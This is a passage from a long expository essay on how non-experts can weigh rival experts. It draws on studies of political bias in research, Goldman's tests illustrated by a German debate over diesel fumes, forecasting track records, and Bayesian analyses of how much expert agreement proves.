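Neither side disputes that competent teams with the same data and question reached very different answers. A single paper on such a question should not change a reader's view much, even if its authors have no political views. If the differences are mostly random, averaging the results of many teams will largely cancel them out. If they are partly political, an average over teams that share the same politics will still be skewed, so the reader should also look for work by people who would have preferred a different answer.

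### Peer review and self-censorship

Researchers' politics may also affect which studies get published. In a 1975 experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a paper that compared the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building with that of other students. The paper had two versions, identical except that the activists were better off in one and worse off in the other. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher ratings to the version in which the activists were better off.

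More recently, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to judge an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. The researchers rated the same design more highly when the study's conclusion suited the liberal left. They showed no such preference when judging a study on a topic without political implications.

This could be partly reasonable, because a reviewer with good grounds to think a finding false should suspect a hidden flaw in the study. But those grounds may come from earlier papers that were judged the same way, and then the field will treat its own preferences as evidence. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, found a related effect in an experiment with 2,425 economists, who agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to someone outside the mainstream of economics.

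Reviewers filter papers much as a social media feed filters experts, so even a mild preference for politically welcome conclusions can make the published studies look lopsided. The imbalance grows if researchers with unwelcome results are also less likely to submit them.

Surveys suggest that many academics keep some of their views to themselves. In 2024 Clark and colleagues published a survey of 470 American psychology professors about ten taboo conclusions, most of them about differences between the sexes or between racial groups. Some professors were certain a given conclusion was true, while others were certain it was false. Those who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true said they censored themselves more, so a reader who counted public statements would overestimate how many psychologists reject them. Tenured professors said they censored themselves as much as those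 without tenure, though their jobs were much safer.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech, surveyed over 6,000 American faculty members in the same year. About 35% said they had toned down something they wrote to avoid controversy, compared with 9% of social scientists in a 1954 survey, during the McCarthy era. Conservatives were more than twice as likely as liberals to say they could not express their opinions freely. People who worry about this subject may have been more likely to answer both surveys. Toning down a paper can also be harmless to readers, for example when it means removing a needless insult.

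Fear of exposure may have affected the immigration experiment too. Borjas and Breznau note that the organisers could see each participant's views, so some opponents of immigration may have claimed to be moderate. An essay published by Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of opinion in universities, argues that researchers with similar politics also have similar taboos. If so, some studies will never be proposed, and no survey of reviewers would detect that.

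### How much bias reaches print

Jay Van Bavel and colleagues argued in 2020 that there is little direct evidence of political bias in psychology's published findings, although most psychologists lean left. Scientists also want to be accurate and to be seen as good scientists, and they can gain credit by exposing a colleague's mistake. Bias in a reviewer's ratings or a professor's private opinions may therefore have little effect on what the field publishes.

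Their best evidence comes from replication. If psychologists accepted left-leaning results on weaker evidence, those results should fail more often when others repeat the studies. Reinero and colleagues tested this by having people from across the political spectrum rate the slant of 194 psychology papers that others had tried to replicate. Liberal-slanted findings were about as likely to replicate as conservative-slanted ones. The team included both Van Bavel and researchers who expected to find bias.

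This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But replication mainly exposes flukes, and results from a biased measure can replicate perfectly. Suppose a questionnaire counts opposition to a welfare programme as hostility to the poor. Every careful study that uses it will find conservatives more hostile, because the result is built into the questions. Replication also cannot reveal what researchers never studied or published.

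Textbooks can add a slant that the original papers lack, as the audits of psychology textbooks suggest, although the auditors had their own opinions too. Readers have more reason to be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on how researchers defined a word such as "prejudice" than of one that depends on a count of deaths.

### Which statements a slanted source will not falsify

In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Bounded Distrust*, Scott Alexander argues that people can learn a great deal from sources they know to be slanted. Alexander, a liberal who does not trust Fox News, would still believe the channel if it reported a mass shooting at a baseball stadium, with live footage. Fox may choose stories and commentators to suit its politics, but it does not invent shootings, and a false report would cause an enormous scandal.

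In terms of Bayes' rule, a source has a different likelihood ratio for each kind of statement. Suppose Fox would report a stadium shooting with probability 0.99 if it happened and 0.0001 if it did not, a ratio of 9,900. If its commentators would blame the shooting on immigration policy with probability 0.9 when the policy was at fault and 0.8 when it was not, the ratio for blaming the policy is only about 1.1. Someone who gives Fox a single grade for reliability will trust the commentators too much or the news of the shooting too little.

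Alexander applies the same reasoning to experts. He describes Swedish researchers who faced misconduct proceedings after finding that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes, and he thinks a more welcome finding would not have received such scrutiny. Yet he knows of no public statement by criminologists flatly denying the finding. Climate scientists, by contrast, have signed statements that people are warming the planet. Alexander infers that biased experts may obstruct research they dislike but seldom jointly assert a specific falsehood, so a clear joint statement deserves considerable trust.

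Reading sources in this way requires attention to exact wording. Alexander jokes that Soviet citizens knew to expect famine when the government promised a "good" harvest instead of the usual "glorious" one. He admits that this kind of reading is a hard skill and that he may be wrong to trust his own judgement.

The CDC page raises a serious objection to the method. People learn what a source will not do by watching what it has done, and until 2025 almost anyone would have said that the CDC would never cast doubt on its own vaccine research like this. The limits on what the CDC would say had depended on its staff and their procedures, and Kennedy could overrule both. A reader who relied on those limits would have been misled when the stakes were highest.

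The method still works on the new page if the reader starts again and reads the wording closely. Kennedy had control of the page and had long blamed vaccines for autism, but the text does not state that vaccines cause it. When KFF Health News asked his department for a specific study showing a link, its spokesman did not respond. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Kennedy's own research had still not produced evidence of one. Officials so eager to find such evidence would probably have publicised any they had. But President Trump had publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism while ordering changes to the childhood schedule, so the limits on what an agency's web page states may not apply to the president who controls the agency.

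## How a non-expert can compare rival experts

When two experts contradict each other in public, each can usually accuse the other of bias, and listeners still have to decide whom to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence listeners can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings by people able to judge expertise (including those reflected in degrees and appointments), signs of bias, and track records.

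### A television debate about diesel fumes

In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann tries some of these tests on a German dispute. In 2018 German cities were discussing bans on diesel cars because the air in some streets contained more nitrogen dioxide than European law allows (40 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a year). At the end of that year Germany's society of lung specialists published a position paper, based on about 400 studies, concluding that the gas can harm elderly and ill people even below the limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest doctor, wrote a reply signed by 113 other people, most of them doctors. On 27 January 2019 he debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show.

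Köhler's most striking argument was that smokers inhale nitrogen oxides at a million times the concentration found in the street, so if the studies were right, regular smokers should die within a few months. He also said that the researchers had confused correlation with causation.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if non-experts cannot find out for themselves whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. The claim that smokers usually live longer than a few months is exoteric. But Köhler's argument also depends on the esoteric assumption that short puffs of a concentrated gas are at least as harmful as breathing a little of it day and night, perhaps with asthma or a weak heart. The charge about correlation is esoteric too, because judging it requires knowing how the researchers allowed for other differences between people on busy and quiet streets. A viewer could easily accept the whole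 argument because the part about smokers was obviously true.

Goldman says that people have direct justification for believing an argument's conclusion when they can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion. Non-experts can rarely do this in a technical dispute, but they can sometimes check one step. In February 2019 the newspaper *taz* reported arithmetic mistakes in Köhler's comparison with smoking. Köhler admitted them but stood by his conclusion. Anyone with the right figures could have redone the sums. As with Friedman's broken citation, though, the mistakes discredit one argument and do not show that the air is dangerous.

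Indirect justification comes from how well someone argues. The listener infers that the better performer probably knows more and is therefore probably right. Goldman's example is a debate in which one expert has an answer to every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never answers back. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce them and some people are paid well for seeming authoritative.

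This test favoured Köhler on the talk show because he was quick-witted, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and kept citing numbers and studies. Grundmann thinks the test deserves little weight, since a quack can perform as well as a real expert or better. The test is even weaker on television if producers choose guests who speak well.

A non-expert is safer looking only for a failure to respond at all. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, imagines someone who rejects evolution and says that no fossils show animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that this is not a reply. But if the critic had said that two of the animals were reptiles, that would have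 looked like a reply, and the listener could not have faulted it without knowing that it was false.

### Supporters, titles and interests

Köhler's 113 signatures are few compared with the number of people who could have signed, since the lung society alone has thousands of members. Many of those who did not sign may have had no opinion, so the signatures are weak evidence of how the profession was divided. According to Grundmann, the overwhelming majority of scientific experts agreed with Wichmann, and viewers could have found this out with a quick search. In 2021 the World Health Organization lowered its guideline for nitrogen dioxide from 40 micrograms to 10. Such agreement is stronger evidence the more independently the experts reached it, but outsiders can seldom see how independent they were.

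Both men had the title of professor. Viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that Wichmann did research on the harm nitrogen oxides cause, while Köhler was a hospital director who had written a textbook on lung medicine but had never studied these gases. Grundmann considers this a good reason to prefer Wichmann. But Köhler was also a former president of the society whose paper he was attacking, which makes the comparison harder. Anderson ranks expertise on a scale that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and active researchers, to leaders of the field, and counts leading a professional society as a sign of the highest level. Köhler ranks very high if the question belongs to lung medicine, and much lower if it belongs to epidemiology. It belongs mainly to epidemiology, because the harm shows up in comparisons of large populations and not in any one patient, but a viewer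 might not know that.

Experts also earn their titles for past work. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he denied that a virus causes AIDS. Good training does not prevent elementary mistakes either. Gelman (2020), in *Which experts should we trust?*, quotes newspaper advice on judging medical studies from a doctor and medical journalist trained in biostatistics. The advice included the same wrong definition of statistical significance that most psychology textbooks give.

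Goldman says that if a non-expert has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, they should trust the other expert more. One of Köhler's co-authors, the engineer Thomas Koch, had developed diesel engines at Daimler. This is a reason for some caution about their paper, and funding does predict conclusions in drug trials, but it is not evidence that Köhler himself had anything to gain. His supporters could reply that epidemiologists get grants more easily if the air seems dangerous. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest kind for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they might consult will probably share it.

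### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence a non-expert can get. But someone who cannot judge an expert's present answer apparently could not have judged the earlier ones either. Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (non-experts can judge it too) at another. In his example, ordinary people in 2001 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, non-experts can conclude that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is.

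A car owner may not understand a mechanic's diagnosis but can tell whether the car starts afterwards. Goldman points out that such successes are stronger evidence of competence when there were many possible answers. Suppose a breakdown has ten equally likely causes. A fraud who guesses will name the right one for three cars in a row with probability 1/1,000, while a mechanic who is right 90% of the time will do so with probability 0.73, which is about 729 times as likely. A customer who started at odds of 100 to 1 against the mechanic being competent should now be about 88% confident that he is. Three correct answers to yes-or-no questions would be less than 6 times as likely from the competent mechanic as from the fraud, and would leave the same customer only about 6% confident.

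If someone who has proved their expertise in this way trains a student or recommends a colleague, a non-expert has some reason to trust that student or colleague too, though some experts are better teachers or stricter examiners than others.

Track records can mislead when many people make predictions and the public hears mainly about the successful ones. If 1,000 pundits guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, about 31 will get all five right by luck. An outsider therefore needs to see a forecaster's full list of predictions.

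In many disputes, non-experts also cannot observe which expert was right. If street air shortens lives, it slightly raises the death rate in a city of a million people, and nobody can identify the victims. An eclipse would show viewers whose prediction was right, but no later event would have settled the talk show's dispute for them. Grundmann adds that fields such as history, mathematics and philosophy do not make the kind of predictions needed for such a check.

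Even a visible success may not show that an expert's advice was sound. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes that if new brake pads work well, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Even years after an event, experts sometimes cannot agree on what happened. One study linked the recession that began in 2008 to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while other research suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions.

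### How well experts predict

Outsiders usually lack a record of how accurate experts' predictions have been. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting one. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events, then compared their estimates with what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they were on average about as accurate as someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. Specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible happened.

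The experts most in demand with journalists tended to make less accurate forecasts, so fame did not help identify the good forecasters. Style of thinking was a better guide. Experts who drew on many ideas and often qualified their views did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. A listener who prefers confident, simple answers will therefore tend to trust the wrong experts, at least in politics.

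These results do not show that expertise in general is worthless. Tetlock chose questions that were hard to answer, often about events years away, and the experts still clearly beat undergraduates. An engineer who says a bridge will hold works from much better theory and much quicker feedback.

A later project shows that a long track record can identify skill. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, which a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events, most of which were settled within about a year. The organisers labelled the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, compared with about 2% expected by luck. Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. But few of the experts a reader meets have a scored record of hundreds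 of forecasts.

In a British study, experts made better predictions about the pandemic than the public did. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 people in fields such as epidemiology and statistics, and 2,086 members of the public, to predict quantities such as the number of deaths by the end of the year. Each person gave ranges that they were 75% sure would contain the true figures. The experts' ranges contained them 44% of the time and the public's 12%. A non-expert would have been right to prefer the experts' forecasts to their own, and to have less confidence in them than the experts did.

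### Whether anyone with web access can apply the tests

Anderson thinks ordinary citizens can judge whom to trust on scientific questions, and that democracy depends on it. She tells them to judge experts' honesty and responsiveness to criticism as well as their expertise. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, quotations taken out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. People evade criticism when they refuse to share data without a good reason, take their ideas to the press before other experts have examined them, or keep repeating a claim that others have refuted. Anderson also counts it against someone if they promote a theory in another field that the public knows to be baseless. She then tells citizens to check whether the trustworthy experts agree, using reviews of the research, surveys of researchers and statements by scientific academies.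 If the experts do not agree, she advises suspending judgement.

She claims that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can do this, and tests the claim on global warming. She limits herself to the first few results of a simple Google search and prominent links from them. Wikipedia alone was enough. It led to a survey in which 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change said human activity was a significant cause. It also had an article on a petition against the consensus with 31,072 signatures. Only 3,697 signatories (12%) claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signatories who said they had a doctorate in climate science, it found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign.

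This exercise is good evidence that the information was easy to find in one important case. But Anderson knew the answer before she started, and Wikipedia's editors had already done most of the sorting. Someone who suspected those editors of bias would have learned much less from it. A reader also has to remember to look, and Anderson concedes that millions of people never investigate what they hear.

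### Whether the tests fail when people need them

Levy accepts that people use tests like Goldman's and that the tests weed out some bad sources. But he argues that they fail in the disputes that last, because if a track record or a missing degree could settle a question, it would usually have done so already. Suppose the tests point clearly to the right expert in 90 disputes out of 100, and those 90 soon die down. The ten that people still argue about are the ones where the tests gave no clear answer.

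In a long dispute, both sides can usually point to some evidence in their favor on every test. Industries that want to create doubt can hire fluent speakers. Critics of mainstream climate science had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines point to Robert Malone, who says he invented the technology behind some of those vaccines. Dissenters can also set up their own institutes and award their own prizes. If most experts disagree with them, they blame groupthink. An outsider can't judge that accusation without knowing how much scientists in the field normally rely on one another.

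Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field judges a question in another. Trespassers' verdicts are usually less reliable than those of the field's own experts. Levy thinks a non-expert who tries to settle a lasting dispute with Goldman's tests is doing much the same thing with even less training. Recognising a trespasser can also take expertise. Some philosophers give the physicist William Happer as an example because he denies that people are warming the climate, but climate science draws heavily on physics, so a non-expert may struggle to tell whether he is outside his field.

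Goldman partly answers this by comparing experts with eyewitnesses. A juror who did not see a crime can still learn that one witness was somewhere else at the time, or has poor eyesight. Investigating a witness is separate from investigating the crime, and often easier. Levy would reply that in a lasting dispute, the facts about the experts are disputed too. That was partly true of Köhler, whose standing depended on which field one thought the question belonged to. But it was easy to discover that he had never done research on nitrogen oxides, and people could see why that mattered without understanding epidemiology.

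Levy concludes that the tests only extend trust that people already have. A reader who prefers Wichmann because of his Wikipedia page is trusting Wikipedia, and perhaps the universities and journals it mentions. Someone who trusts a fringe institute will go through the same steps and prefer its experts. On this view, people who end up with bad experts have usually checked credentials, but against bad sources.

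Levy seems right that no test works without some earlier trust. But the tests can still help people who start with the wrong sources, because hardly anyone trusts only those. Someone who rejects climate science may still rely on their doctor and the weather forecast, and can come to trust other sources through them. Some checks also don't depend on an institution's word. Köhler's arithmetic, for example, was wrong no matter who pointed it out. And a test that often fails can still provide weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio a little above 1. Levy's argument does rule out great confidence in a verdict that rests only on such tests when both sides do fairly well on them.

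Levy proposes making reliable sources easier to recognise. When buyers and sellers stopped knowing one another personally, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and laws to show who was creditworthy, and he thinks information needs something similar. He admits this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies too much power.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

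Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes a different problem, which can arise even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In some fields, outsiders can see success for themselves. They can tell whether an axe hits its target, and they know that planes rarely fall out of the sky. But in fields like number theory they cannot, because most people could not tell a good proof from mechanically generated nonsense.

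Outsiders can sometimes get round this through a neighbouring field. They cannot judge particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physics. Nguyen's "cognitive islands" are fields with neither visible successes nor links to fields that have them, so only an expert can recognise another expert. He suggests morality and art as likely examples, and perhaps philosophy. Other fields may come close for a time, as high finance did before the 2008 crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check. He calls such cases swamps.

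On what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, people have to choose advisers by using their own judgement of the subject, which magnifies whatever accuracy or error they start with. Suppose two advisers answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 10%. A person who is right 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the advisers', will agree with the good adviser on 66% of questions and with the bad one on 34%. If they adopt the answers of the adviser they agree with more, they will go from 70% right to 90%. Someone who starts at 30% and follows the same reasonable procedure will choose the bad adviser and end up at 10%. Nguyen calls this second person's situation a runaway echo chamber, because consulting experts makes their errors worse and they have only their own judgement with which to detect the problem.

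Nguyen rejects some philosophers' conclusion that expert advice is useless in such fields, because few people are complete beginners in morality and partial knowledge is enough to recognise someone who knows more. If a teacher keeps producing arguments that a student had missed and finds convincing on reflection, the student has good reason to think the teacher knows more. But two people who start with very different views will choose different advisers, so they cannot settle their disagreement by asking an expert. Nguyen thinks this problem has no solution on a true island.

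Grundmann replies that, in the sciences, non-experts should first trust the institution. Science normally admits only people with training or talent, makes them compete, and rewards rigour and criticism. Non-experts can therefore start by treating working scientists as experts, then follow the view that most of them share, without having to judge any particular scientist. They should stop deferring if they learn that the institution has broken down, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. Levy could fairly call this one more case of extending trust. The approach also offers little help in morality or art, which have no comparable institution.

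### How non-experts choose in practice

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, observe that nobody had systematically studied how non-experts decide which experts to trust. They draw instead on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people judge messages in general. Mercier found that people are not especially gullible. They give more weight to speakers who were in a position to know, have been right before, hold the majority view and have reason to be careful. These criteria closely resemble Goldman's tests. But people also consider whether a message fits what they already believe, while Goldman's non-expert has no opinion on the subject, or none worth relying on.

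Anderson describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues that shows how much this difference matters. Participants saw a supposed climate science author's photograph and impressive academic credentials, along with a statement that global warming posed either a high or a low risk. The table shows how many agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

| Participants' values | Author said the risk was high | Author said the risk was low |
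|---|---|---|
| Favour equality and collective action | 89% | 51% |
| Favour hierarchy and individual freedom | 23% | 86% |

The credentials were equally good in every case, so participants must have judged the expert partly by the conclusion. That can be reasonable for someone with good evidence of their own, as it can be for peer reviewers. But people who do this on a question they cannot judge will accept only experts who agree with them. Nguyen describes a similar problem on what he calls cognitive islands, although climate science is not one of them.

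Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo add that some non-experts find it hard to follow an argument, while others misjudge who is trustworthy, for instance because they dislike the speaker's politics. They use a simple model to show why this creates a dilemma for an honest expert who can send only one message. An accurate but complicated message persuades listeners who trust the expert and can follow it, but makes listeners who neither trust the expert nor follow the message more hostile. A simplified message persuades trusting listeners who could not have followed the details, but puts off distrustful ones who notice that it is inaccurate. They assumed these reactions rather than measuring them. Still, a crude public statement is weak evidence that its author doesn't understand the subject, because a competent expert may have simplified it on purpose.

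Non-experts have some ability to judge research directly. In 2020 Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short, plain descriptions of 27 social-science studies that other teams had tried to repeat. The participants were right about which studies had replicated 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. If they were equally good at spotting successes and failures, one person's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.59/0.41). Forecasters in the SCORE project did considerably better, though they judged different studies.

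Other participants also saw how strong the original evidence was, as a number with a short explanation. They were right 67% of the time, which raises the ratio to about 2. The researchers had calculated the number and written the explanation, so the improvement came from a reliable summary that the participants were willing to believe.

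## How much agreement among experts proves

A non-expert who cannot tell which of two experts is right can still ask how many other experts agree with each. Whether to side with the majority depends on how those experts reached their opinions.

### The case for counting heads

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, above one half. It also assumes that the members are independent, so that learning that one is right does not change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

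Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time and their votes are independent, like coin tosses. In a group of three, all are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. The majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101, because the share of correct votes often falls below half in a small group but rarely does in a large one. If each expert were right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 would be wrong about 98% of the time.

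These figures apply before anyone knows how the vote went. Once the result is known, a reader's confidence should depend on the margin. Each expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so every supporter multiplies the odds by 1.5 and every opponent divides them by the same amount. If 11 experts all agree, a reader who started at even odds should be about 99% confident. If the experts split 6 to 5, or 51 to 50 in a larger group, the same reader should be only 60% confident, the same as after hearing from one expert.

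Adding experts can also make a majority less reliable if the new ones know less. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Real experts are almost never independent in Condorcet's sense, a condition that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". Even experts who vote in secret or have never met read the same studies and learn the same methods, so evidence that misleads one will tend to mislead the others.

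Suppose the available evidence points the right way on 75% of questions, and each expert is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 25% the evidence is misleading, and each expert is right only 30% of the time. Each expert is then right 60% of the time overall, a majority of 11 about 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 75%. Larger groups can't exceed 75%, because the majority of a very large group will be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general version of this result, in which large groups are better than small ones but can still be wrong.

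A group of experts can do worse than its members. Suppose three experts are all right on 40% of questions, while on the other 60% two of them make the same tempting mistake and only the third is right. If each is the third expert equally often, each is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes that philosophers had argued about this possibility without estimating how much harm dependence between experts' opinions does.

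### What a second opinion adds

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Agreement from a thousand of them gives an outsider no more reason to accept a claim than the guru's word alone. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if everyone heard it from the same source.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a second opinion does count. Let C be the claim, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that another does. The likelihood ratio for the first expert's belief is P(X given C) / P(X given not-C). The chance that both experts believe the claim is the chance of X multiplied by the chance of Y once X has happened. This holds whether C is true or false, so

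ratio for both = ratio for X × P(Y given X and C) / P(Y given X and not-C)

The last fraction measures how much evidence the second expert adds. Its numerator is the chance that the second expert agrees with the first when the claim is true, and its denominator is the chance that they agree when the claim is false. A second expert who blindly follows the first always agrees, so both chances are 1, the fraction is 1, and the second expert adds no evidence.

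The same is true of someone who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student who rolls a die in a logic exam, writes the opposite of a neighbour's answer if it shows six, and otherwise copies the answer. The two sometimes disagree, and if the neighbour is good at logic, the student is usually right too. But someone who has already seen the neighbour's answer learns nothing more about the problem from the student's.

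A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and the first expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. That endorsement should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 75%. Suppose the second expert would then agree with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. Their agreement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so the two opinions together are 4.5 times as likely, and the reader's confidence should rise to 82%. If the second expert would agree with a false claim with probability only 0.3, the combined ratio would be 9 and the reader's confidence should rise to 90%.

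Two sources are conditionally independent when, given that the claim is true, or given that it is false, one's report does not change the chance of the other's. A second opinion can count without fully meeting this standard. Goldman says this can happen when the second expert has run a separate experiment, or has listened to the first expert's reasons and looked for objections that the first had missed.

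Good experts agree whenever they are both right, so frequent agreement does not prove that they copy one another. Barnett points out that two experts who each answer five in six yes-or-no questions correctly must agree on at least two thirds of them.

A minority's opinions can be stronger evidence than a majority's. Suppose each expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. If ten experts all repeat one colleague's opinion, the eleven together still have a ratio of 3. Three equally good, fully independent opponents have a combined ratio of 27, so starting from even odds, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the minority. Goldman says he would not tell a non-expert to prefer creationists to evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

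The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. Goldman's reply seems right for secondary sources, given how much textbook authors borrow from earlier books.

### Followers who choose well

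Some philosophers think Goldman gives too little weight to experts who follow other experts. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Alexandra (2014) finds the argument persuasive in *What to Believe Now*, a review of a later book in which Coady developed it. The argument relies on what Coady calls meta-expertise, the ability to recognise who the experts are. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would have known which colleagues deserved to be believed, so their agreement would still give outsiders a reason to believe it.

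A colleague who follows a leading expert without looking at the evidence for a claim can still give an outsider reason to be more confident in it. In a simple example, the expert is equally likely to be sound, and right 90% of the time, or unsound, and right 50% of the time. An outsider who cannot tell which should be 70% confident in what the expert says. If a colleague who follows 80% of sound experts and 20% of unsound ones decides to follow this one, the chance that the expert is sound rises from 50% to 80%, and the outsider's confidence should rise to 82%.

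A leader who is wrong is more likely to be unsound, and so less likely to have this colleague as a follower. That makes Goldman's fraction about 2, so the colleague is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady's point is therefore a good reason not to ignore followers, but Goldman's formula already allows for it. However many careful colleagues endorse the leader, the outsider's confidence should never exceed 90%, because even a sound leader is wrong one time in ten.

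Barnett uses another exam to discuss a related argument that Jennifer Lackey made in 2013. Anna gives one answer to a logic problem, Beth gives the other, and Chad copies Beth. Lackey would say Chad's answer still counts for something if, before copying it, he checked Beth's answer or at least considered whether she was good at logic. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, give the similar case of two experts who rely on the same new book but judge it separately using their own training.

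Barnett agrees that a check can matter, but only if it could have changed the answer. If Beth is right 10 times in 12 and Chad corrects half of her mistakes, they will agree on a correct answer 10 times in 12 and on a wrong one once in 12. Their agreement should therefore raise an outsider's confidence from 83% to 91%. If Chad always keeps Beth's answer after checking it, his agreement should leave the outsider's confidence at 83%.

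Barnett's own test is whether someone who knew how the two people worked could have predicted their agreement. The test also applies to people who have never influenced each other. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chick by the way it walks, and one person judges it by the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because the millions all use the same method and so count as one opinion.

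### How many independent experts a group is worth

Many expert opinions are numerical estimates, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure. For these, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r. Their effective number is

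n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average would scatter around the truth. If one expert's error has variance v, the average of m independent estimates has variance v/m, and the average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

| Number of experts | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
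|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.2, 100 experts provide about as much information as 4.8 independent ones, and no number of experts can provide more than 5 independent ones would. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low". Asking 900 more experts of the same kind would raise the effective number of independent experts by about 0.2, while asking one equally accurate expert whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it by 1.

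The formula assumes that the experts' errors average out to zero over many questions, so it does not account for a field that always errs in the same direction. It also treats every pair of experts alike, although members of the same school usually share more errors than members of different schools. It does not apply directly to yes-or-no votes. The correlation is between the experts' errors rather than their opinions, and a reader can seldom measure it without knowing the true answers to many past questions. The table is therefore most useful as a warning that even mild dependence can make a large group only as informative as a few independent experts.

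### How sensible people can follow one another into a mistake

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how a group can reach a false consensus even though each member reasons well. They called this an information cascade. Coady uses such work to explain what is right in Goldman's suspicion of relying on how many experts agree.

Suppose experts announce one after another whether a treatment works. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. The first follows her own evidence. The second also follows her own, even if it conflicts with the first's announcement, because the two pieces of evidence then balance each other.

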